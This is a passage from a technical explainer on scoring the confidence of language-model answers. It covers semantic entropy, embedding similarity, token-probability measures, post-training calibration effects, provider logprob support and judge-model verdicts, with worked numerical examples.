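The discrete form of semantic entropy gives every answer equal weight. Another form weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it, so a cluster of likely answers counts for more than a cluster of unlikely ones. In the first version of their 2025 framework, Bouchard and Chauhan called the weighted form unbounded and therefore unsuited to normalisation.

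Whether this entropy has an upper limit depends on how the software treats the cluster weights. An estimate that averages negative log-probabilities has no upper limit. For example, a long answer may have a probability of $10^{-20}$, whose negative natural logarithm is about 46. If the software first rescales the cluster weights to sum to 1, the entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of clusters, which is at most $\log(m+1)$, so the conversion for the discrete form works here too.

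UQLM now normalises both forms. CVS Health's *Semantic Negentropy (Token-Probability-Based)* again gives the divisor as $\log m$, but the listed scores for GPT-4.1-mini's answers fit $\log 11$ for both forms. They are also consistent with weights that sum to 1. Where all eleven answers agreed, the weighted entropy was zero to six decimal places, whereas a single cluster with a weight of, say, 0.9 would have given a nonzero value. For the question with seven E's and four A's, weighting raised the entropy from 0.655 to 0.669 and lowered the score from 0.727 to 0.721. The weighted entropy corresponds to shares of about 61% and 39%, compared with 64% and 36% by counting.

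The two forms also need different data. LM-Polygraph, another open-source library, offers both. Its "sum" option requires the log-probabilities of the resamples, while its "frequency" option needs only their texts (*Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.semantic_entropy*).

Neither form measures how far apart two clusters are or how much the answers within a cluster vary. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) identifies both as weaknesses and reports that semantic entropy becomes less effective as models write longer one-sentence answers. This is probably because longer answers contain more details on which they can differ. If each of six answers includes one detail that the others lack, mutual entailment may fail for every pair. The score is then 0 whether the details are trivial or central. The paper replaces the clusters with pairwise similarities and reports better results than semantic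 entropy for Phi-3 and Llama 3 on question answering, summarisation and translation.

### Similarity between embeddings

An embedding represents a text, or a token in its context, as a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should have embeddings that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings' directions match, on a scale from −1 to 1.

BERTScore works on tokens. For each token of one text it finds the most similar token of the other and averages these best matches. Doing this from both sides gives

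$$P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t \in y}\max_{t' \in y_j} \mathbf{e}_t\cdot\mathbf{e}_{t'}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{|y_j|}\sum_{t' \in y_j}\max_{t \in y} \mathbf{e}_t\cdot\mathbf{e}_{t'}, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, with its length set to 1. Bouchard and Chauhan average $F$ over the resamples and apply no further conversion. BERTScore tolerates changes of wording better than exact match, but words that have nothing to do with the disputed fact can raise it. Compare "It was Chicago." with "It was St. Louis.", and suppose that "It", "was" and the full stop each have a best match of 0.95, "Chicago" and "Louis" 0.60, and "St." 0.55. Then $P$ is 0.86, $R$ is 0.80 and $F$ is 0.83, even though the answers name different cities.

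BLEURT also compares pairs of texts, but its developers trained it to reproduce human judgments of similarity. The confidence score is again the average over all resamples. Bouchard and Chauhan used a version called BLEURT-20, whose output can fall slightly below 0 or above 1. Setting such values to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, would keep scores in range but create a few ties. Bouchard and Chauhan no longer list BLEURT among the library's scorers.

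Whole-answer cosine similarity has to be rescaled. If $c$ is the average cosine similarity between the original answer and the resamples, the score is

$$\text{NCS}(y) = \frac{c + 1}{2}$$

With similarities of 1 for each of the three identical resamples, 0.92 for "It was Chicago, Illinois." and 0.70 for "It was St. Louis.", the average is 0.924 and the score is 0.96.

The formula is correct for the full theoretical range of cosine similarity, but answers to the same question share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so their similarity is rarely negative and few scores fall below 0.5. If similarities run from 0.4 to 1 in practice, the scores run from 0.70 to 1. For example, GPT-4o's answer of 20 dollars was wrong and one resample in five gave a different amount, but the rescaled cosine was at least 0.923. This bound follows because the demonstration lists 0.923 as the product of the rescaled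 cosine and a token-probability score that cannot exceed 1.

The scale also depends on the embedding model. UQLM defaults to all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that CVS Health describes as a balance between speed and quality. An operator who switches embedding models has to choose the threshold again.

Similarities can be averaged, or a small model fitted on graded answers can take them as inputs and learn how much weight to give each comparison. The model can learn, for example, that a similarity of 0.85 is low for a particular kind of question.

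### The Olympics answer on six scales

The same wrong answer scores between 0.60 and 0.96, depending on the formula. The last column shows the scores if all five resamples were "It was St. Louis.", so that none supported the original answer.

| Scorer | Calculation for the actual resamples | Score | Score if all five resamples were St. Louis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match rate | 3/5 | 0.60 | 0 |
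| Non-contradiction probability | 1 − (3 × 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.93)/5 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Entailment probability | (3 × 0.98 + 0.785 + 0.02)/5 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Semantic entropy score | 1 − 0.451/log 6 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Semantic sets score | (6 − 2)/5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Rescaled cosine | (0.924 + 1)/2 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

Exact match and the two NLI averages fall to nearly zero, as a confidence score for this answer should. Rescaled cosine falls only from 0.96 to 0.85, so the answer would still pass a threshold of 0.8. The semantic entropy and semantic sets scores do not change, because one cluster still has five members and the other has one, and neither score depends on which cluster contains the original answer.

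To deal with this, UQLM's semantic entropy scorer can, by default, replace the original answer with another from the sampled set, chosen according to the clusters. In the last column's scenario, this should replace Chicago with St. Louis, the answer in the larger cluster. But the same rule would replace a correct St. Louis answer with Chicago if most of the resamples were Chicago, as they are in the actual example. An operator who wants to score the answer the user has already seen should turn this option off.

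### The number of resamples

The conversion of semantic entropy has a further side effect. Suppose a model is evenly split between two meanings. Its entropy is $\log 2$ however many answers it gives, but the divisor grows with $m$:

| Resamples | Cluster sizes | Semantic entropy score | Semantic sets score | Share of resamples that agree with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
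| 5 | 3 and 3 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 15 | 8 and 8 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| 99 | 50 and 50 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

When answers are evenly divided between two meanings, the share of agreeing resamples approaches one half as the number of resamples grows, but the semantic entropy and semantic sets scores keep rising towards 1. Both formulas compare the observed variety with the greatest variety that $m+1$ answers could show, and two meanings among 100 answers is far below that maximum. A semantic entropy score of about 0.75 can therefore mean that five of six answers agreed or that sixteen answers were evenly divided between two meanings. Scores from runs with different numbers of resamples are not comparable, so a threshold chosen with 15 resamples will generally be wrong for five.

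Using $e^{-\text{SE}}$ as the score would remove this dependence for a fixed split. It equals 0.5 for two equal clusters at any $m$, and 0.64 for the Olympics answers. It ranks answers in the same order as the normalised score when $m$ is constant, so AUROC would not change. The disadvantage is that its lowest value is $1/(m+1)$ rather than 0.

With few resamples, these scores can also take only a few values. Exact match rate with five resamples can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. The semantic entropy score has 11 possible values for six answers, and none lies between 0.75 and 1, so thresholds of 0.8 and 0.95 accept the same answers. With one resample, each of these two scores has only two possible values. The NLI and embedding averages vary more finely, though much of that variation may reflect differences in wording.

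Chance is a larger problem. If each resample independently agrees with the original answer with probability $q$, the standard error of the observed share is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/m}$, so halving the error takes four times as many resamples. When $q$ is 0.8, the error is 0.18 with five resamples and 0.10 with 15. Five resamples would all agree with the original about 33% of the time, giving a perfect score to an answer that the model would contradict in one attempt out of five. With 15 resamples, this happens only 3.5% of the time.

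UQLM generates five resamples by default. These may be enough to detect when a model's answers vary widely, but they give a poor estimate of how often the model would repeat any particular answer.

### Temperature

Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature. Take a question on which a model chooses between two cities with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1. If the original answer is the likelier city, the expected share of agreeing resamples is as follows:

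| Temperature | Probability of the likelier city |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.67 |

The model and the question are the same in all of these rows. Close to temperature 0, every answer scores 1, so the scores can't rank the answers. At very high temperatures the text degenerates, and agreement falls even for answers the model strongly favours. In longer answers the temperature acts on every token, so its effect accumulates and is harder to predict.

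UQLM samples at a temperature of 1 by default, which may not suit every model. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Models via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* tested several measures of semantic confidence across models and question-answering datasets. Optimising a single temperature parameter consistently improved both calibration and discrimination, and worked better than commonly used fixed temperatures and more complicated calibration methods. Temperature is therefore worth tuning before choosing a threshold, because changing it afterwards shifts the scores.

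### Models whose answers hardly vary

A tuned temperature helps only if the resampled answers vary. In the later version of their framework, Bouchard and Chauhan tested four models and found that entailment-style scorers were strong baselines but became less effective when the resamples varied little.

GPT-4.1-mini answered 200 multiple-choice questions at temperature 1, with ten resamples for each, and got 77.5% right. On four of the first five questions, all eleven answers were the same letter, but one of those four answers was wrong. CVS Health used half of the questions to choose a threshold of 0.72 that balanced precision and recall, then tested it on the other half. The threshold kept 98% of the correct answers, but only 78% of the answers it accepted were correct, about the same as the model's accuracy on the full set. It was low enough to accept a split of seven to four. A stricter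 threshold would have removed more errors, but no threshold could distinguish the unanimous answers that were wrong from those that were right.

More resamples can help detect rare disagreement. If a model gives a different answer 5% of the time, five resamples have a 23% chance of including at least one such answer, and 15 have a 54% chance.

Some commercial interfaces do not let users set the temperature, so the provider's setting determines how much the answers vary. Rephrasing the question can produce more varied answers, but they may then disagree because of the new wording. The scores would also need a new threshold, since they would no longer measure agreement among answers to the same prompt. If the interface returns token probabilities, they can still distinguish between answers whose resamples are all identical.

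## Scores from token probabilities

A model can give eleven identical answers to each of two questions, for an agreement score of 1 on both, even if it gave the chosen letter a probability of 0.99 on one question and 0.85 on the other. Token probabilities show this difference. They already lie between 0 and 1, so the only step left is to combine them into one score per answer.

### Joint probability and length

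The simplest score is the joint probability of the answer, $P(y \mid x)$, the product of its token probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_L$. For "It was Chicago." this is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.64 × 0.99, or 0.55. It is the chance that the model would write exactly this text when sampling at temperature 1.

Each additional token multiplies the joint probability by a number no greater than 1, so long answers get low scores. If every token has a probability of 0.95, the joint probability is 0.81 for four tokens and 0.13 for 40, although no token in the longer answer is less certain. EleutherAI, a research group that maintains software for testing language models, describes the same bias in multiple-choice tests, where the joint probability favours shorter options.

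The usual remedy is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities and then undo the logarithm:

$$\text{LNP}(y) = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p_t\right) = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{L} p_t\right)^{1/L}$$

This length-normalised probability is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, 0.86 for the Olympics answer. It is also the reciprocal of perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text:

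$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p_t\right) = \frac{1}{\text{LNP}(y)}$$

The perplexity here is 1.16. A perplexity of 2 gives a score of 0.5, the score a model would get if it chose between two equally likely tokens at every step. The exponent in the LNP formula is the negative of Manakul and colleagues' baseline, the average negative log-probability. According to CVS Health's *uqlm.scorers.white_box.WhiteBoxUQ*, UQLM normalises for length by default.

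Length normalisation can change the ranking of answers, and therefore AUROC, because the exponent $1/L$ varies between answers. The Olympics answer has a higher joint probability than the 40-token answer above (0.55 against 0.13) but a lower geometric mean (0.86 against 0.95).

The correction has a cost of its own, which is dilution. A single doubtful token affects the geometric mean less and less as the answer grows:

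| Answer | Joint probability | Geometric mean | Lowest token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens, all at 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 40 tokens, all at 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 4 tokens, one at 0.1 and the rest near 1 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| 40 tokens, one at 0.1 and the rest near 1 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.10 |

If the token with probability 0.1 is the date or name the user asked for, the 40-token answer is probably wrong, yet it passes a threshold of 0.9.

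The geometric mean also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models give an answer a joint probability of 0.25, but one splits it into two tokens and the other into four. Their scores are 0.50 and 0.71. EleutherAI's evaluation software therefore divides the log-probability by the number of bytes in the text, which is the same for every model. A single model always uses the same tokenizer, so differences in tokenization matter mainly to an operator who wants one threshold for several models.

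### The least likely token

The minimum token probability avoids dilution by ignoring every token except the least likely one:

$$\text{MTP}(y) = \min_{t}\, p_t$$

The minimum token probability for the Olympics answer is 0.64, from "Chicago". CVS Health's *Minimum Token Probability* describes the score as a way to find the "weakest link" in an answer that the model otherwise wrote with high confidence. The minimum always lies between the joint probability and the geometric mean, which are 0.55 and 0.86 here.

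The minimum token probability tends to be lower in longer answers because they have more places where the model could have chosen another word. Suppose one token in 20, at random, is a free choice of wording with a probability below 0.5. A four-token answer has a 19% chance of containing at least one such token, and a 40-token answer has an 87% chance. A low minimum in a long answer may therefore come from a choice between "but" and "however". The minimum works best on short answers, where the least likely token is often the one that states the fact.

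### Entropy and margin

Many interfaces also return the $k$ most probable tokens at each position, including tokens that the model did not write. UQLM requests 15 by default. A scorer can calculate the entropy of these $k$ probabilities and convert it in the same way as semantic entropy:

$$s_t = 1 - \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_{t,i}\,\log p_{t,i}}{\log k}$$

Here $p_{t,i}$ is the probability of the $i$-th most likely token at position $t$. The score is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if $k$ tokens share it equally. The score for the whole answer can be the average over all positions or the lowest score at any position.

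Suppose the alternatives to "Chicago" were "St." at 0.22, "London" at 0.05 and "Paris" at 0.03. With $k = 4$, this position scores 0.37. If the remaining 0.06 is spread evenly over eleven more tokens, the score with $k = 15$ is 0.56. The model is equally uncertain in both cases, but $\log 15$ is almost twice $\log 4$. Thresholds chosen for one value of $k$ don't carry over to another, just as semantic entropy thresholds don't carry over to a different number of resamples.

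A vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, and the formula ignores everything below the cut-off. Some scorers first rescale the $k$ probabilities so that they sum to 1, which helps in some cases and not in others. With $k = 15$:

| Probabilities at one position | Share below the cut-off | Score without rescaling | Score with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens at 0.02 each | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0 |
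| One token at 0.30, 14 at 0.001 each | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

The second row could describe the surname of an obscure person, where one candidate leads and hundreds of others each have a tiny probability. The leading token has a probability of only 30%, yet both scores exceed 0.8. An operator can detect such positions by subtracting the sum of the returned probabilities from 1.

The margin needs only the two likeliest tokens:

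$$\text{margin}_t = p_{t,1} - p_{t,2}$$

At the "Chicago" position, the margin between the two most likely tokens is 0.64 − 0.22, or 0.42. If the margins at the other three positions are 0.85, 0.95 and 0.98, the average is 0.80. The margin distinguishes two tokens with similar probabilities from one token well ahead of many unlikely ones. In the second row of the table it would therefore be about 0.30, much closer to the leading token's actual probability than either entropy score.

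Entropy and margin at a position are the same whichever token the model writes there. If the model had sampled "St.", which had a probability of 0.22, the margin would still be 0.42. This doesn't matter at temperature 0, because the model always writes the most likely token. At higher temperatures, both measures can give a high score to an answer that contains an improbable token, so neither replaces the probability of the token itself.

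### Averages over several answers

CVS Health's *Monte Carlo Sequence Probability* averages the length-normalised probability over the original answer $y_0$ and its $m$ resamples:

$$\text{MCSP} = \frac{1}{m+1}\sum_{i=0}^{m}\text{LNP}(y_i)$$

In the Olympics example, the original answer and its three exact copies each have a geometric mean token probability of 0.86. If "It was Chicago, Illinois." has a geometric mean of 0.41 and "It was St. Louis." has 0.72, the average over all six answers is 0.76.

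CVS Health presents this as more robust than the probability of a single answer. It does reduce the effect of chance in any one sample, but it gives every answer to a question the same score, so a Chicago answer and a St. Louis answer would both get 0.76. The formula also doesn't compare the answers with each other, so six answers naming six different cities would score 0.80 if each had a geometric mean of 0.80. Since this score takes as much compute as an agreement score, an operator who has already generated the resamples should compare their contents too.

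### Fixed sets of labels

Some tasks allow only a few answers, such as the letters A to D or the categories of a news archive. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, divide the probability of the chosen label by the total for all permitted labels:

$$\hat{c}(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y' \in \mathcal{Y}} P(y' \mid x)}$$

where $\mathcal{Y}$ is now the set of permitted labels. Two invented questions show the effect:

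| | A | B | C | D | All other tokens | Raw score of A | Renormalised score of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Question 2 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

On the first question, half of the probability is on tokens such as "The", which would start a sentence rather than give a bare letter. Renormalisation removes this doubt about format and keeps the doubt about which label is right. It also reverses how the two questions rank by confidence, so it can change AUROC.

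Xie and colleagues measured the change on five open-weight models. On four classification tasks, Gemma 3 4B's average AUROC rose from 0.51, about chance, to 0.74, while GLM-4 9B's stayed at 0.82. The most likely explanation is that Gemma put more probability on tokens outside the label set than GLM did. Across all their models and tasks, AUROC fell in five of 35 cases, by at most 0.018, although Xie and colleagues call the improvement consistent.

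Renormalised scores depend on the number of labels. The most likely label scores at least 0.5 when there are two labels and at least 0.25 when there are four, so a threshold of 0.5 would accept every answer to a yes-or-no question.

A label may also be missing from the list of returned tokens. Xie and colleagues requested the 20 most likely tokens and gave any label not among them a probability of 0. The error is usually small, since a missing label can't be more probable than the last token on the list. But when only one label is on the list, its score is exactly 1, so all such answers tie.

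If the labels are longer than one token, the formula again has a length bias, because a two-word category has more probabilities to multiply than a one-word category. EleutherAI describes a further correction that subtracts the log-probability the model gives the option without the question. The difference measures how much the question raised the chance of that option. This correction requires another call to the model.

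The same formula works with "Yes" and "No" as the labels. Xie and colleagues use these labels for open-ended questions by asking the model, as a judge, whether its own answer is correct.

### The probability of a wording

Outside fixed label sets, many different texts can express the same claim. The probability of the claim is a sum over all of them:

$$P(\text{claim} \mid x) = \sum_{y\ \text{expressing the claim}} P(y \mid x)$$

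A token-probability score counts only the probability of one wording, not the total across all wordings with the same meaning. Suppose a model answering a question about a country assigns a probability of 0.35 to "USA", 0.33 to "America" and 0.30 to "United States". The country's total probability is 0.98, but no single answer scores above 0.35.

In the Olympics example, "It was Chicago." and "It was Chicago, Illinois." name the same wrong city. After "Chicago", the full stop has a probability of 0.99, which leaves at most 0.01 for a comma. The longer sentence therefore has a joint probability below 0.006 and a geometric mean no higher than 0.42, compared with 0.55 and 0.86 for the shorter one. The scores differ only because of how the model tends to end its sentences.

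Tokens outside the answer itself can raise the score. A model that repeats the question in its answer adds words it is unlikely to get wrong. "The city that hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics was Chicago." has 11 tokens if each word and the full stop count as one. With "Chicago" still at 0.64 and the others at 0.99, the geometric mean is 0.95. Set phrases, punctuation and the later parts of names have the same effect. For example, "Louis" is almost certain after "St."

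Instructing the model to reply with only the answer removes most of this padding. An operator can also score only the tokens that state the fact, though software then has to find them. Scores are easier to compare when every answer has the same form, but a false statement that was common in the training text can still be the most probable wording. For example, GPT-4o's wrong answer of 20 dollars had a token-probability score of at least 0.923, a lower bound derived in the same way as the one for its rescaled cosine.

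### Post-training

After a language model learns to predict text, its developers train it further to follow instructions and solve problems, a stage called post-training. Xie and colleagues argue that some kinds of post-training push token probabilities towards 0 and 1.

A small example illustrates the argument. Suppose that, among questions a model can't tell apart, label A is correct 60% of the time and label B 40%. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to A. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict example answers, and its average loss on these questions is

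$$-0.6\log q - 0.4\log(1-q)$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.6$, the calibrated value. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the answers that the model produces. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. The model earns most by always choosing A, so training keeps raising A's probability even though A is right only 60% of the time. Common methods limit the size of each step, but the direction is the same. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse answers. It rewards a growing gap between the two relative to the starting model, and does not require the probabilities to match any frequency.

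Xie and colleagues tested this on Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model. They trained three copies on the same data for 1,600 steps, one with supervised fine-tuning, one with the reinforcement learning method GRPO, and one with DPO. The averages below cover only the four classification tasks, where the score comes from the answer's own tokens. Their overall averages also include tasks scored by the model's "Yes" or "No" about its own answer.

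| Version of Qwen3 4B | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 82% | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 89% | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| After GRPO | 86% | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| After DPO | 87% | 0.79 | 0.12 |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly improved both calibration and discrimination. The evidence that reinforcement learning harmed them is weaker. Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that GRPO and DPO degrade the reliability of confidence, but both methods produced a lower ECE than the released model had, which they attribute to higher accuracy. The drop in AUROC after GRPO is small enough that another training run might reverse it. The released model had also already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment includes no version from before that stage. Since the training data covered the same tasks as the test, the ECE of 0.02 may not hold for unfamiliar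 questions.

The released model's scores show the predicted pattern. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Xie and colleagues looked up documents whenever the model's score for its own answer, calculated from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that led to a lookup only from 25% to 31%, so 6% of the scores lay between those values. About 69% of the scores were 0.9 or higher, but only 54% of the answers were correct, so more than a fifth of these high-scoring answers were wrong. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change in threshold increased the share of questions that led to a lookup from 2% to 84%.

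Scores crowded near 0 and 1 can still rank answers fairly well, and the released model's AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.83. But the crowding gives an operator little control over how many answers a threshold rejects. The problem is also worse in some models than in others. Across the same four classification tasks, the average ECE of the five released models ranged from 0.04 for GLM-4 9B to 0.25 for Gemma 3 4B.

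Supervised fine-tuning can reduce accuracy if the example answers differ too much from the model's usual style. Training Qwen3 4B on the original solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, cut its accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%. Training it instead on correct solutions it had written itself raised its accuracy to 94.6%.

### Answers that follow reasoning

Many models now write a long chain of reasoning before the answer. The probabilities of the answer's tokens then depend on that reasoning as well as on the question. If $r$ is the reasoning text, the probability of the answer given the question alone is an average over every chain the model might have written:

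$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, r)$$

The interface can at best return $P(y \mid x, r)$ for the one chain the model wrote. Suppose 60% of chains conclude that the city was Chicago and 40% St. Louis, and the model then states its conclusion with probability 0.99. Either answer scores 0.99, although the model would choose Chicago only about 60% of the time. The score misses the uncertainty in the reasoning because the model is mostly copying a conclusion by the time it writes the answer.

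Including the reasoning tokens in the geometric mean doesn't solve this, because a chain of several thousand tokens consists largely of wording choices and routine steps. Resampling works better, since each new answer comes with a new chain and the resamples would split between the two cities. Xie and colleagues' experiments don't show how much reasoning weakens the link between an answer's token probabilities and its correctness. For GSM8K, where the model reasons before it answers, they scored the model's verdict on its own answer instead.

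### Which interfaces return token probabilities

Providers return probabilities as natural logarithms, or logprobs, so a logprob of −0.446 means a probability of 0.64. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (December 2023) described a limit of five alternative tokens per position, but OpenAI's *Create chat completion* now lists a limit of 20. The interface sometimes returns fewer than requested. The logprobs cover the tokens of the visible message.

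The newest models have a stricter rule. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the request for logprobs unless they turn reasoning off. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra let developers turn it off, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models says that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol don't either, so the same restriction presumably applies to them. The text of the reasoning tokens is also hidden. The best OpenAI models therefore offer no white-box scores, and developers who want such scores from the others have to turn reasoning off.

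Google introduced logprobs for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). They cover the chosen token and its most likely alternatives. Developers can request 1 to 20 alternatives, according to the documentation of LangChain, a library for building applications on language models. Google also returns the average log-probability of the whole answer. The exponential of this average is the length-normalised probability, so an average of −0.148 gives the Olympics answer's 0.86 directly. The chosen token may be missing from the list of alternatives, as Google Cloud notes, so software that calculates a margin or renormalises over labels should read the chosen token separately. Google says the per-token scores cover "response tokens" and does not mention reasoning tokens in that description.

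Anthropic lets developers call its Claude models through an interface compatible with OpenAI's. In June 2026, the Chinese edition of its guide to that interface, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, listed the logprobs field as ignored.

| Access | Probabilities of answer tokens | Alternatives per position | Probabilities of reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Only with reasoning off | Up to 20 | No |
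| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | None | No |
| Gemini on Vertex AI | Yes | Up to 20 | Not documented |
| Claude through the OpenAI-compatible interface | No | None | No |
| Open-weight model on the operator's own hardware | Yes | Set by the operator | Yes |

Actual behaviour can differ from the documentation. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, developers reported that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the chosen token's probability but gave a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. Another report, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, describes GPT-5.1 returning an empty list of logprobs whenever the developer forced it to answer in a fixed format, as an operator with a fixed set of labels might want to do.

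Such failures can occur without an error message. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* states that the interface silently ignores most unsupported fields. Scoring software should therefore check that it has received token probabilities before multiplying them. The product of an empty list is 1, so any answer returned without probabilities would otherwise get a perfect score.

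## Scores from a judge model

Token probabilities depend on how an answer is worded, so an operator who wants to know whether its claim is right can have a judge model assess the claim. The scorer converts the judge's reply into a confidence score.

### Converting verdicts into numbers

In Bouchard and Chauhan's 2025 framework, the judge receives the question and the proposed answer and is told to reply only "Correct", "Incorrect" or "I am not sure", without answering the question again. The prompt repeats these instructions, partly in capitals, to keep the judge from adding anything else. The table applies this and five other conversions to the Olympics answer, using some further invented values.

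| Judge's output | Conversion | Olympics answer |
|---|---|---|
| One of three verdicts | Incorrect = 0, not sure = 0.5, correct = 1 | "I am not sure" gives 0.50 |
| Number from 0 to 100 | Divide by 100 | 85 gives 0.85 |
| Point $k$ on a scale from 1 to 5 | $(k-1)/4$ | 4 gives 0.75 |
| Probability of the word "True" | P(True) | 0.72 |
| Probabilities of the three verdicts | Expected value | 0.65 |
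| Scores from several judges | Mean | (0.50 + 0.85)/2 = 0.675 |

The first three conversions are versions of one formula. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, convert a number $c$ on a scale from $l$ to $u$ as

$$s = \frac{c-l}{u-l}$$

Subtracting $l$ matters when a scale starts at 1. Dividing a five-point rating by 5 would turn the middle rating of 3 into 0.6, and no answer could score below 0.2.

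P(True) comes from Kadavath and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). The scorer prompts a model to say whether an answer is true or false, and uses the probability that the next token is "True" as the score. If "True" has a probability of 0.72 and "False" 0.24, the score is 0.72, or 0.75 after renormalising over the two labels. Bouchard and Chauhan's library lists P(True) as a white-box scorer, although it needs an extra call in which the model judges the answer.

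The expected value uses the probabilities of all the verdicts:

$$s = \sum_{v} v\,P(v) = 0.5\,P(\text{not sure}) + P(\text{correct})$$

Suppose the first judge's probabilities were 0.10 for "Incorrect", 0.50 for "I am not sure" and 0.40 for "Correct". The expected value is then 0.65, although the most likely verdict, "I am not sure", is worth 0.50. Swapping the 0.10 and 0.40 would leave the most likely verdict unchanged but lower the expected value to 0.35. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues for the expected value because keeping only the most likely verdict discards the rest of the distribution.

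### Self-judges, external judges and stated confidence

Bouchard and Chauhan compared how well Gemini 1.0 Pro and an external judge assessed Gemini's answers to six sets of questions. Measured by F1-score, which combines precision and recall, Gemini did better on three sets and the external judge on the other three. These results give no general reason to prefer an external judge, though they may not hold for newer models.

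A judge also differs from a model that states its confidence in the same reply as its answer. Giving both together takes only one call, but the number is likely to reflect the reasoning that led to the answer, including any mistake in it, and the method can't score an answer that another model wrote. Other researchers ask the model for a number afterwards. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) does so in a separate call, tells the model to give no reasoning and divides the reply by 100.

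In some experiments, the model forecasts its success before attempting an answer. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model forecast its chances of resolving 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its average forecast was 62%, but it resolved only nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have had by forecasting 50% every time. The AUROC was 0.71, so the forecasts still ranked the problems usefully. Because such a forecast estimates the model's ability to solve a problem rather than the correctness of a particular answer, it isn't a confidence score in the sense used here.

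Much of the recent evidence on leading models is about the confidence they state while answering. It shows how these models use a numerical scale, but a judge model that reads a finished answer might behave differently.

### The value of "I am not sure"

A single judge's scores rank the answers in the same order whatever value between 0 and 1 "I am not sure" gets, but the value affects thresholds and averages. Suppose one judge rates an answer "Correct" and another rates it "Incorrect", while both are unsure about a second answer. If "I am not sure" scores 0.5, both answers average 0.5. If it scores 0.3, the first answer ranks higher, and if it scores 0.7, the second does.

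If the three values were read as probabilities, answers judged "Incorrect" would never be right, those judged "Correct" would always be right, and those in between would be right exactly half the time. Bouchard and Chauhan took the values from Chen and Mueller and offer no measurements to support spacing them equally.

The middle value can't be the same for every task. If "not sure" gave no information about whether an answer was correct, the best estimate would be the answering model's overall accuracy on the task. For Gemini 1.0 Pro, that accuracy was 28% on NQ-Open, a set of open-ended factual questions, and 70% on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems. A score of 0.5 would therefore be too high on NQ-Open and too low on SVAMP. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) assigns a confidence of 25% when a model refuses to choose an answer to a four-option question,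 because a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right.

Using more phrases doesn't remove the problem. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) lists ten, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each with a stated range 0.1 wide. Although the prompt includes these ranges, their equal widths are still an assumption about how the model will use the phrases.

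*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tests whether models use such phrases coherently. The researchers give a model a number, ask for a phrase that describes it, and then ask what number the phrase represents. A coherent model should give roughly the original number. A judge could pass this test by consistently equating "not sure" with 50%, even if only 30% of the answers it is unsure about are correct. Graded answers are needed to measure how often the answers given each verdict are correct, and calibration uses them to replace the assumed values.

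### Round numbers

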